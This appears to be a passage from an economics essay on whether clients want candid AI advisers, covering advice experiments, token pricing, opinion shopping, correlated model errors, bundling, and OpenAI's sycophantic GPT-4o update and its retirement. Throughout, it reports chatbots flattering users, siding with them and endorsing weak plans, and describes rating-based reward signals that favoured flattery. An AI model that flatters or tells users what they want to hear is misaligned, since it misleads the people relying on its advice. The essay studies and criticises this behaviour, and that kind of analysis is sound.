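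A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose users want a certain share of an AI's arguments to support their side, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from that ideal. Users liked the chatbot with 62 percent supporting arguments slightly more than the one with 77 percent, so their ideal would be about 69 percent, just below the midpoint. Both chatbots are within 8 points of that ideal, but an AI that took the user's side only 10 percent of the time would be 59 points away, and users would dislike it intensely.

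These numbers should not be taken literally. People may have rated the two chatbots almost equally because they barely noticed the difference, and the ideal may depend on the subject. Hearing that you treated your sister badly threatens your view of yourself in a way a tax calculation does not. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects closer to a person's identity or ego. Financial questions can be of either kind. A saver who asks how to split her money between two funds mostly wants information, while one who asks whether her stock picks were sensible may be hoping for praise.

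Neither experiment tested the product a supporter of candid AI would want to sell, an AI somewhat more candid than ChatGPT but still fair to its users. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

### Trust without heeding

Someone who likes and trusts an adviser may still not act on the advice. Maier and colleagues tested this by entering people in a lottery for £97 and asking them to make a binding decision about how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with an AI, others discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third group didn't discuss it with anyone.

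People trusted the AI more than the human adviser, by 5.6 to 4.4 on a 7-point scale. They also found its advice better and more convincing, even though they recognized it was more inclined to agree with them. With both advisers, the more people felt the adviser agreed with them, the less they suspected manipulation.

But the donations hardly differed. They averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. People who talked to the AI reported that it changed their minds slightly more than those who talked to a person did, but the donations don't support this. With about 150 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

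One reason may be that the AI gave people little advice to follow. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised a person and suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It never openly challenged a person's plan. There is no correct amount to give to charity, and a good adviser takes the client's wishes into account. Still, an adviser that moves this far toward its client's wishes is unlikely to change the client's mind.

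The AI's higher trust ratings are also weak evidence of how it would compare with a professional. It outperformed amateurs who made little effort, writing about 65 words per conversation compared with the AI's 525. More than a third of the people those amateurs advised did not believe they were talking to a human. When Cheng and colleagues held the text constant and changed only the label, people rated the same reply higher if they thought a human had written it. People seem to trust AI advice for its content, despite its source.

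### Financial advice from language models

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice about money comes from South Korea. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their choice. OpenAI's models had produced both from the same information.

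About 81 percent revised their portfolios. Of these, 95 percent moved toward the recommendation, on average covering about half the distance. To measure the overall effect, Choi and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a line from 0, the conservative recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. The portfolios of people who had seen the aggressive recommendation were on average 0.37 further along the line than those of people who had seen the conservative one, or about 37 percent of the distance between the two recommendations. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

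The Korean employees followed advice much more than customers in the German brokerage trial, where most of the few who accepted advice followed none of it. But the Korean employees, like the participants in Boston, saw the advice whether or not they wanted it, and had no real portfolio to unwind. They also followed whichever advice they happened to get. The two recommendations changed how much risk people took but did not detectably change their expected return for each unit of risk. An AI that gave worse advice might have influenced them just as much.

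The laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that investors do not necessarily recognize good financial advice, and that an AI adviser's personality can lead them to trust a system more even when it advises them worse.

The quality of the advice therefore matters, and the evidence suggests it is fairly good. Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing, sent these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life. Nearly all the simulated savers put money in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Newer and rival models gave similar advice. The advice mostly matched what a textbook would recommend, although nothing in the models' design requires this and a developer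 seeking engagement might have preferred flattery.

The advice depended on how people asked. The AI recommended a higher share of stocks in response to requests written by men than to requests written by women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical requests. Simulated savers who followed the advice given to men had around 5 percent more wealth at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to women. A client who leaves something out, or frames the question around a favorite idea, can get worse advice even if the AI isn't flattering them.

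Flattery would be most expensive for a client who has already fallen for a fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether seven leading models would suppress their warnings for such investors, using 3,360 conversations about legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments. The models did better than a comparison group of 1,201 people, both at spotting fraud and at resisting pressure from investors who wanted to believe. Models may resist pressure more easily here than when the subject is a quarrel between friends, because whether a fund is fraudulent is largely a matter of fact.

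A group led by Sinan Aral at MIT is trying to separate these two kinds of case. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the group distinguishes numerical sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer toward what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, where it only flatters and reassures. The researchers plan to adjust an AI's answers using both kinds, ask people how confident they were at the start and how far they recognize the sycophancy, and measure the effect on how well they decide. LaMontagne describes the work as still in progress and gives no results. Only numerical sycophancy is incompatible with candor, so if the results separate the effects of the two kinds, they could show whether an AI can please its users without misleading them.

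### What this does to the lessons from finance

Lesson 1, that free, unbiased advice finds few takers, looks weaker with an AI. Half of adults say they have asked a chatbot about money, while only 5 percent of the German customers accepted an adviser's offer. The two figures measure different things, since the Germans received an offer they had not asked for and chatbot users arrive with a question. That difference matters because people may welcome advice they can ask for privately and on their own terms. But they also choose the questions, so a saver can ask which fund to buy next and never ask whether she should be picking funds at all. The second half of the lesson, that people follow little of the advice, still holds in a milder form, since the Korean employees who moved at all went about halfway toward the advice.

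Lesson 2, that clients think better of advice that fits their beliefs, carries over almost unchanged. In Boston, advice that contradicted people's beliefs scored about 0.6 points lower on a 9-point scale. In the live chats about personal conflicts, disapproval lowered the AI's rating by about 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, nearly the same fraction of the range. AI advisers also provide agreement, as all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested did. The new finding is that people want agreement only up to a point, and that they can learn something from an adviser who mostly agrees with them. A developer could probably make a typical chatbot slightly less flattering without losing many users, though nobody has shown how far a developer could go.

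There is less evidence on lesson 5, that clients pay for trust and reassurance. Chatbots can evidently win trust within minutes, while a human adviser may need years of meetings. Choukhmane and colleagues note that automated investment services, which also offer cheap advice, have spread much more slowly than chatbots, possibly because they provide less of the conversation and emotional support that clients value. In the Gennaioli model, trust leads clients to act by giving them the courage to invest. Trust in the AI had no comparable effect in the donation experiment, although giving to charity takes little courage.

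Reassurance alone also seems to have limited appeal. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the normal one did, while apparently doing less to reduce their errors. But people liked the sycophantic one slightly less. They weren't paying for either chatbot, though. A client who pays an adviser for years may value peace of mind more than someone who spends four minutes on a tax question.

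## What changes when advice costs almost nothing?

A client with $500,000 pays $5,000 a year to an adviser who charges 1 percent of assets. AI companies mostly charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. Sending it 20,000 tokens about the client's finances would cost 8 cents, and getting 5,000 tokens of advice back would cost 10 cents. For $5,000, the client could have this 18-cent consultation almost 28,000 times.

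The comparison favors the AI because a human adviser may also place trades, handle paperwork and take calls when the market falls. Longer AI work also costs more. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with the same model costs $0.58. A thorough analysis by an agent, an AI system that works through many steps on its own, can cost hundreds of times as much as a short consultation. Reading 200 research papers of 125,000 tokens each would cost $100, and writing a million tokens of notes and conclusions would add $20. The $120 total is still only about a fortieth of the annual fee.

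These prices are marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more piece of advice from an adviser that already exists. Building the adviser is a large fixed cost, which a company can spread over millions of customers. A leader may need a separate, secure system that can read classified documents, and far fewer people would share its cost. If a government spent $20 million on a system that 20 ministers each consulted 500 times a year for four years, each consultation would cost $500, not counting tokens. Whoever pays for the system may also want a say in how it behaves.

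Cheap AI makes it easier for savers to get advice. They can afford it, and they get an answer within minutes. It also doesn't require them to have a minimum balance or move their money first, as some advisers in the Boston audit did.

Leaders rarely faced these obstacles in the first place. A prime minister doesn't personally pay the treasury's economists and can usually see them the same day. Leaders mainly gain speed and quantity, such as an overnight analysis of thirty options when the staff would have managed three. But they still have to read it, and an answer of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, or about a quarter of an hour's reading. They also have to trust the adviser and be willing to change course.

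Even a little effort can put people off getting advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an online game in which 69 participants made forecasts for an imaginary city. In some rounds, they could see a recommendation from a "personal AI" if they typed a code within a few seconds. They obtained the advice in 51 percent of rounds with four-character codes and 25 percent with ten-character codes, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 did not obtain it in any of these rounds. The longer codes came later in the game, so some participants may have lost interest by then.

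People may be even more reluctant to ask for AI advice when more is at stake. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake.

### Do people listen to advice they did not pay for?

Lesson 1 was that few people accept unbiased advice even when it is free, so cutting the price from $5,000 to 18 cents would probably not have won over the German customers who turned down free advice. Clients might even listen less when advice is cheap, because some experiments suggest that people give more weight to advice they have paid for.

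In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) asked 73 students to date events in US history, such as the founding of NATO, and paid them for answers within ten years of the correct date. Students could then see another student's guesses before giving a final answer. The guesses were free for one set of 15 questions and cost $4 for another. Gino measured the weight each student gave the advice by dividing how far they moved toward the other student's guess by the distance between that guess and their first answer. A student who first answered 1940, saw a guess of 1960 and changed to 1950 gave it a weight of 0.5.

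In a second experiment, 88 people received the advice and paid for it whether they wanted it or not.

| | Share who took the advice | Average weight they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Free, optional | 95% | 0.46 |
| $4, optional | 56% | 0.72 |
| Free, imposed | All | 0.42 |
| $4, imposed | All | 0.62 |

In the second experiment, participants still gave paid advice more weight, even though nobody had a choice about buying it. This matters because when people can choose, those who buy advice may be the ones who value it most. Gino attributes the extra weight to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people use something more because they have already spent money on it.

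The students giving advice knew no more on average than those receiving it, so the best policy was to give the advice and one's own judgment equal weight, 0.5 each. Students gave free advice slightly too little weight and paid advice too much. Charging didn't increase the advice's total influence, because fewer students took it. Multiplying the share who took optional advice by the weight they gave it yields 0.44 for free advice and 0.40 for paid advice.

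These results need independent support. Gino was accused of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, according to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. She has since asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on one of her eight claims against the university, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. She has no statement on *Living #136*, the Many Co-Authors page where she can comment on the 2008 paper and its data. None of this shows a problem with the 2008 data.

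*Paying is Believing* (Robalo and Sayag, 2013) found a similar effect in a separate test in Amsterdam. In the test, 166 students bet on whether the true state was Left or Right, knowing that Left had a 40 percent chance. They answered with a number between 0 and 100, where 20 paid best if the state was Left and 80 paid best if it was Right. In some rounds, students could draw a ball from an urn of five, which held one black ball if the state was Left and three if it was Right. Some could draw for free, some could pay to draw, and others had to pay whether or not they looked at the ball.

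Students who paid reacted more strongly to the ball, including those who had no choice about paying. After a black ball, the ideal answer was 74. Students with free draws averaged 66.8, and those who had to pay came closer, averaging 71.4. After a white ball, the ideal was 44. Students with free draws already overreacted, averaging 41.8, and those who had to pay overreacted more, averaging 35.3.

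Robalo and Sayag describe the wider evidence on sunk costs as mixed, and both sets of experiments involved mostly students and small sums. A leader may feel no loss when ignoring advice that the government paid for. If the effect carries over to leaders, cheap AI advice will be somewhat easier to ignore than an expensive consultant's report, which is a disadvantage only when the advice is good.

### Second opinions and opinion shopping

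Cheap advice is also cheap to repeat. A leader can put a yes-or-no question to five AI advisers for 90 cents. If each is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, following the majority raises the leader's chance of getting the right answer from 70 to 84 percent. If all five make identical errors, it stays at 70 percent.

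Opinion shopping means repeating a question, or taking it to another adviser, until someone gives the desired answer. Suppose a leader wants approval for a bad plan, and each of the five independent advisers has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. An open-minded leader would have about the same chance of getting the right answer from the same five advisers.

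More accurate AI advisers make shopping for approval slower, but it remains inexpensive. If each adviser wrongly approved bad plans only 5 percent of the time, the leader would need 20 attempts on average to get a bad plan approved, at a total cost of $3.60. Hiring 20 human consultants would take months and cost far more.

Opinion shopping also misleads the leader's colleagues. Suppose half of all plans are good, and advisers judge both good and bad plans correctly 70 percent of the time. If a leader asks one adviser and reports its approval, the plan has a 70 percent chance of being good. If the leader asks up to five advisers and reports only an approval, the chance is about 55 percent, barely above the 50 percent before anyone asked. Colleagues could protect themselves by agreeing on the number of advisers in advance and asking to see every answer.

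A client who has found advice they agree with may also stop looking for flaws in it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

### Do AI advisers make the same mistakes?

Second opinions from AI are less useful than they would be if the models were independent, because language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several large datasets and found they often gave the same wrong answer. Some of this overlap is expected because companies build new models on top of old ones. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared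 more of their errors, so a leader who consults only the best models may get less varied advice.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. This is a demanding comparison, because a client without the answer key might not know which model is best.

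At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. So when the majority was wrong, some model still had the right answer about nine times out of ten. A leader could learn more by examining the disagreements than by counting votes, although that takes time and some ability to judge the arguments. An opinion shopper would also have plenty of differing answers to choose from.

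The 87 percent figure can make models sound more alike than they are, because it leaves out questions that only some of them got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure, the share of cases with at least one model wrong in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each miss 30 questions out of 100, miss 20 of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer on 15 of those. They agree on 75 percent of their joint failures, but on only 15 of the 40 questions that at least one of them missed, or about 38 percent. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that both miss it always agree, and the useful measure is how often they fail together.

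Models' confidence doesn't reliably identify the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tended to be highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the questions may have contained mistakes.

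Lesson 4 was that removing conflicts of interest is not enough, because advisers may share their clients' errors. This applies to groups of AI advisers too. A Canadian saver who switched advisers would probably have found another who sincerely believed in expensive funds. Likewise, a leader who consults models from three companies may get the same popular misconception from all three, even if none of the companies gains from it. AI makes it cheap to consult more advisers, but the extra advisers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

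One advantage of shared errors is that they make opinion shopping harder. If all five models made identical errors, a leader seeking approval for a bad plan would have a 30 percent chance of getting it, no matter how many models they asked. But a determined leader can reword the question or leave out an awkward fact, and the evidence from savers suggests that models give different advice when people ask differently.

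### How advisers respond to a client's personal AI

Cheap second opinions may also change what human advisers recommend. A minister's economist who suspects that the minister will check the advice with a chatbot can ask the same chatbot first and learn roughly what it will recommend. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser in this position.

The client wants to estimate a number and starts with a guess, m. The adviser recommends s, and with probability p the client also consults a personal AI, which recommends c. The client then takes a weighted average, giving their own guess a weight of 1, the adviser w and the AI k. Without the AI, the decision is

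(m + ws) / (1 + w)

and with it, the decision is

(m + ws + kc) / (1 + w + k)

The adviser wants the decision to be as close as possible to a target, T, but has to choose s without knowing whether the client will consult the AI.

Suppose a minister is deciding how much to set aside for failing banks. The minister's guess is $60 billion, and the adviser privately agrees, but the AI recommends $40 billion. The minister averages their own guess with the recommendations they receive. If the minister never consults the AI, the adviser can recommend $60 billion. If the minister always consults it, the adviser has to recommend $80 billion to bring the average to $60 billion. If there is a 50% chance that the minister consults it, the adviser's best recommendation is about $66 billion, and the minister ends up at $63 billion without the AI or $55 billion with it.

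In general, the adviser's best recommendation is

s = T + (T − m)/w + Δ(T − c)

The second term corrects for the client's own guess, and the third counteracts the AI. The strength of the counteraction is

Δ = (1 + 1/w) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)

where t = k/(1 + w) measures the client's trust in the AI relative to everything else. In the minister's case, t is 0.5 and Δ is about 0.31, so the adviser overshoots by 31 percent of the $20 billion gap between the target and the AI's figure.

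The more likely the client is to consult the AI, the more the adviser exaggerates to counteract its advice. Greater trust in the AI doesn't always have this effect. The adviser exaggerates most when trust is at an intermediate level, because there is little to counteract when the client gives the AI little weight, and exaggerating achieves little when the client relies on it almost entirely.

This discourages candor even if the adviser has no conflict of interest. The economist in the example wants the minister to reach the right figure, but gets the minister closest to it by recommending a figure the economist doesn't believe. If the minister expects this, they may start discounting everything the economist recommends. The model leaves out that response because its clients take each recommendation at face value. When the model includes a penalty for exaggeration, such as damage to the adviser's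 reputation, the adviser exaggerates less.

The adviser's target could be the decision that earns them the largest commission rather than the truth. In that case, always checking with a predictable AI doesn't protect the client, because the adviser can offset its recommendation exactly. The client is safer if the adviser can't tell whether the client will consult an AI or what it will recommend. This protection is weaker when AI models make the same errors, because an adviser who knows what one model recommends can often guess what the others will.

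The rest of the city forecasting game gives the theory limited support. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants recommendations from both an official AI system and the personal AI, final forecasts put about 37 percent of the weight on the official system, 28 percent on the personal AI and 35 percent on the participant's own first forecast. In some rounds, the researchers set the official recommendation to miss the true answer by as much as the personal AI's did, but in the opposite direction. Participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 when the official recommendation was unadjusted. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse, so counteraction may not have helped. The researchers also knew the true answers when they set the recommendations, which a working adviser would not, and the game did not test whether human advisers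 exaggerate in this way.

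## What happens when candor is one feature of a general product?

A saver can replace a financial adviser just for being too flattering, but a user who drops an AI model for the same reason also loses everything else it does well. The same model writes code, searches the web and drafts letters, in a personality its developer chose. Economists call this bundling, which means selling several qualities or services as one product, so that the buyer cannot choose or price them separately.

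Financial advisers also bundle advice with other services. Some advisers in the Boston audit wouldn't give specific advice until the client moved money to their firm. But advice was still a large part of what the client was paying for, while many people who subscribe to an AI model hardly think about how candid it is.

### Why market share does not measure demand for candor

Suppose a buyer chooses between two AI products at the same price. Product A is worth 100 to her for its capability and 0 for its candor. Product B is worth 80 for its capability and 10 for its candor. She buys A because 100 is more than 90. She would pay up to 10 more for a version of A that was as candid as B, but someone who saw only her purchase might conclude that she doesn't care about candor. If every buyer had her tastes, A would have the whole market.

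The same mistake can also make demand for candor appear to surge when nobody's tastes have changed. If B's developer improves B's capability from 80 to 95, B becomes worth 105 and everyone switches to it. To measure demand for candor, a researcher has to hold everything else fixed, as Conlon and Schwardmann did when they compared chatbots that differed by one instruction.

Bundling also affects how much candor developers supply. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence showed that a seller with a single price sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, the one who is only just willing to buy. Let P(x, q) be the highest price at which the seller can find x buyers for a product of quality q. A small improvement in quality raises revenue by

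x × ∂P/∂q

where ∂P/∂q is the extra amount that the marginal buyer would pay for it. The benefit to buyers as a whole is x times the *average* amount they would pay. If the marginal buyer cares less about quality than the average buyer does, the seller provides too little of it for the number of people it serves.

For example, a company might sell a chatbot to 100 people, half of whom would pay up to $30 a month and half up to $20. The company charges $20 and earns $2,000 a month, since charging $30 would bring in only $1,500. It could make the chatbot more candid at no cost. The first half would then pay up to $35, but the second half would dislike the change and pay only up to $19. The company could charge $19 and earn $1,900, or charge $35 and earn $1,750. Both are less than $2,000, so it leaves the chatbot as it is, even though more candor would be worth $250 a month to the first half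 and would lower the chatbot's value to the second half by only $50.

The marginal buyer of a chatbot is more likely to be someone deciding whether to cancel a $20 subscription than a head of government. Spence's model assumes a monopolist. AI companies compete, but they still have the most to gain from pleasing people who are ready to switch. A company can avoid this problem by selling different versions to different people, and AI companies have begun to do so, partly because of what happened with GPT-4o.

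### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept updating it. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes how the company chose the April 2025 update. Engineers made many versions, narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

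The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

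In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and added that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals score the model's responses during training, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

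A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can make a flattering reply outscore a candid one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.64 to 0.58. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58.

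OpenAI says its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy and its testers had not explicitly flagged the problem, although some felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a less forgiving account, in which three employees recalled that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put good results with users ahead of its own experts' doubts.

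The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. Like the buyer of product A, OpenAI could not get the capability it wanted without the flattery.

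This episode is weaker evidence that users dislike heavy flattery than the public outcry suggests. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the people in the trial had liked HH. Those people may have liked something other than the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, or they may have tired of the praise later. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody could find out whether ordinary users would have kept coming back.

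### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5, with no transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within a day or so Altman promised to restore the model for subscribers. Days later, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, GPT-4o was available by default on all paid plans, from $20 to $200 a month, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

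Altman's explanation, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025), was that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. If he was right about performance, these users did the opposite of the buyer in the example by giving up capability for a personality they preferred.

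It is less clear that the protesters wanted flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the protest, found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 percent and of practical dependence, such as users having built their work around the model, in about 13 percent. Many users also objected to losing the choice, whatever they thought of the two models. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

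A larger study covers the protest up to March 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts and used a language model to sort them. About 40 percent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among these:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
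| The model's style or the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

A post could be counted under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. None of the categories is sycophancy. The posts don't show whether a user who praised the model's empathy valued its patience, its agreement or both, and neither does the market. The posts do support lesson 5, that clients pay for trust and reassurance, because trust was the most common reason and users had to subscribe to keep the model.

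The protesters were also few. Wu found only 6,270 accounts, which posted an average of about ten times each. OpenAI (2026) said, when it announced the model's final retirement from ChatGPT, that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users instead would give 800,000.

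Either number may understate how many people preferred the model. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could select a model. Most people also stay with a product's default. But those who cared most about GPT-4o had six months to choose it, so intense demand for its personality seems to have been rare.

OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after the announcement. It said the protests had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over tone. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to give users what they wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

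### What developers promise and measure

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the April update. The Decoder reported in February 2025 that the new edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, called for a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that gives out praise. The rule did not prevent the update because OpenAI wasn't testing whether new models followed it. OpenAI has since said that it will treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when users like the model.

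The strength of a rule also depends on who can override it. The Model Spec has several levels of rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can override those at the highest level, but hints in the conversation can override those at the lowest, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. OpenAI (2025) prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. That is reasonable for swearing, but if hints could override a rule against flattery as easily, a leader who visibly enjoyed praise could get more of it without asking.

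One rule deals directly with financial advice. In the edition OpenAI (2025) published in October, a user asks whether to buy a certain company's stock. The model is supposed to decline to give direct advice, but mention that most people do better with broad index funds than with individual stocks, and offer to set out the case for and against the purchase. A reply that only disclaims expertise counts as a violation. So the model should volunteer the standard textbook advice without giving a verdict, but a minister deciding whether to rescue a bank would probably want a verdict.

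Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Barak was responding to, asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest. It also tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage them to depend on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection.

Published measurements show only roughly whether models follow such rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering every section of the Model Spec that applies to text. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules. GPT-4o followed them 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. These figures cover everything from honesty to formatting, with an average of fewer than three prompts for each of 225 topics, so they provide little evidence about sycophancy in particular.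 The prompts were also simple everyday requests, without a powerful user pressing for agreement.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are more specific. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes sycophancy in an automated audit, in which AI models hold simulated conversations with the new model and grade its behavior. The audit can show whether one model flatters less than another under the same conditions, but not how much candor a customer would accept, because the customer is simulated too. Independent evidence is less encouraging, since all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared still favored the user's side.

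### Can a client buy candor separately?

Developers now let users change a model's manner without changing the model. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, or pick a ready-made personality. By late 2025 the personalities included "candid" as well as "friendly". These settings partly unbundle candor from capability. The buyer in the example could choose product A for its capability and ask it to be candid, which would bring its value to 110 if the request worked.

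Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users detected flattery from ChatGPT by proposing ideas they knew were bad, asking the same question in different ways, and comparing its answers with those of other models. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately suggested weak business plans, and ChatGPT supported all of them. Users then tried to get franker answers by assigning the model a critical persona or rewording their requests. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation.

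People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so they are a poor guide to how many users would ask for candor. Their posts also show what users try, which may not work. Experiments provide some evidence that instructions change how a chatbot responds. Conlon and Schwardmann used them to make a chatbot more flattering, and Cheng and colleagues used them to make one disapprove of its users.

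The disapproving chatbot objected to whatever the user had done, which shows the difficulty with asking for criticism. Suppose that half of a leader's plans are good, and that an AI adviser approves 90 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones. The leader tells it to be tougher, and it now approves 60 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones. Of the plans it approves, 75 percent are now good, up from 60 percent, but it also rejects 40 percent of the good plans, up from 10 percent. Candor requires telling good plans from bad ones, and a harsher tone doesn't make the adviser better at that.

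Companies could use these settings to estimate demand for candor. If everyone uses the same model at the same price, the share of users who choose a candid personality is a much better measure of that demand than market share. It would still be imperfect, because some people may just like a blunt tone and many never open the settings. It would also measure only choosing, the first of the four parts of demand. A user who selects "candid" may switch it off after the first unwelcome answer, or keep it on and ignore the advice.

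A leader can go further and commission a bespoke model with its own instructions and training. This doesn't require exceptional skill or money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were recreating GPT-4o for themselves through OpenAI's API, the service programmers use to access its models. The API still offered GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. A government could build something far more elaborate and ask for a candid adviser or a flattering one.

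### How bundling can protect candor

Suppose the most capable model is also the candid one. Its capability is worth 100 to a leader, but the leader dislikes being contradicted, which lowers the model's value to 90. A flattering rival is worth 80, so the leader chooses the candid model and puts up with the candor. If the developer then adds a setting that turns the candor off, the leader uses it and gets the full 100. Making candor optional helps leaders who want it to get it, but it also lets the leaders who most need contradicting avoid it.

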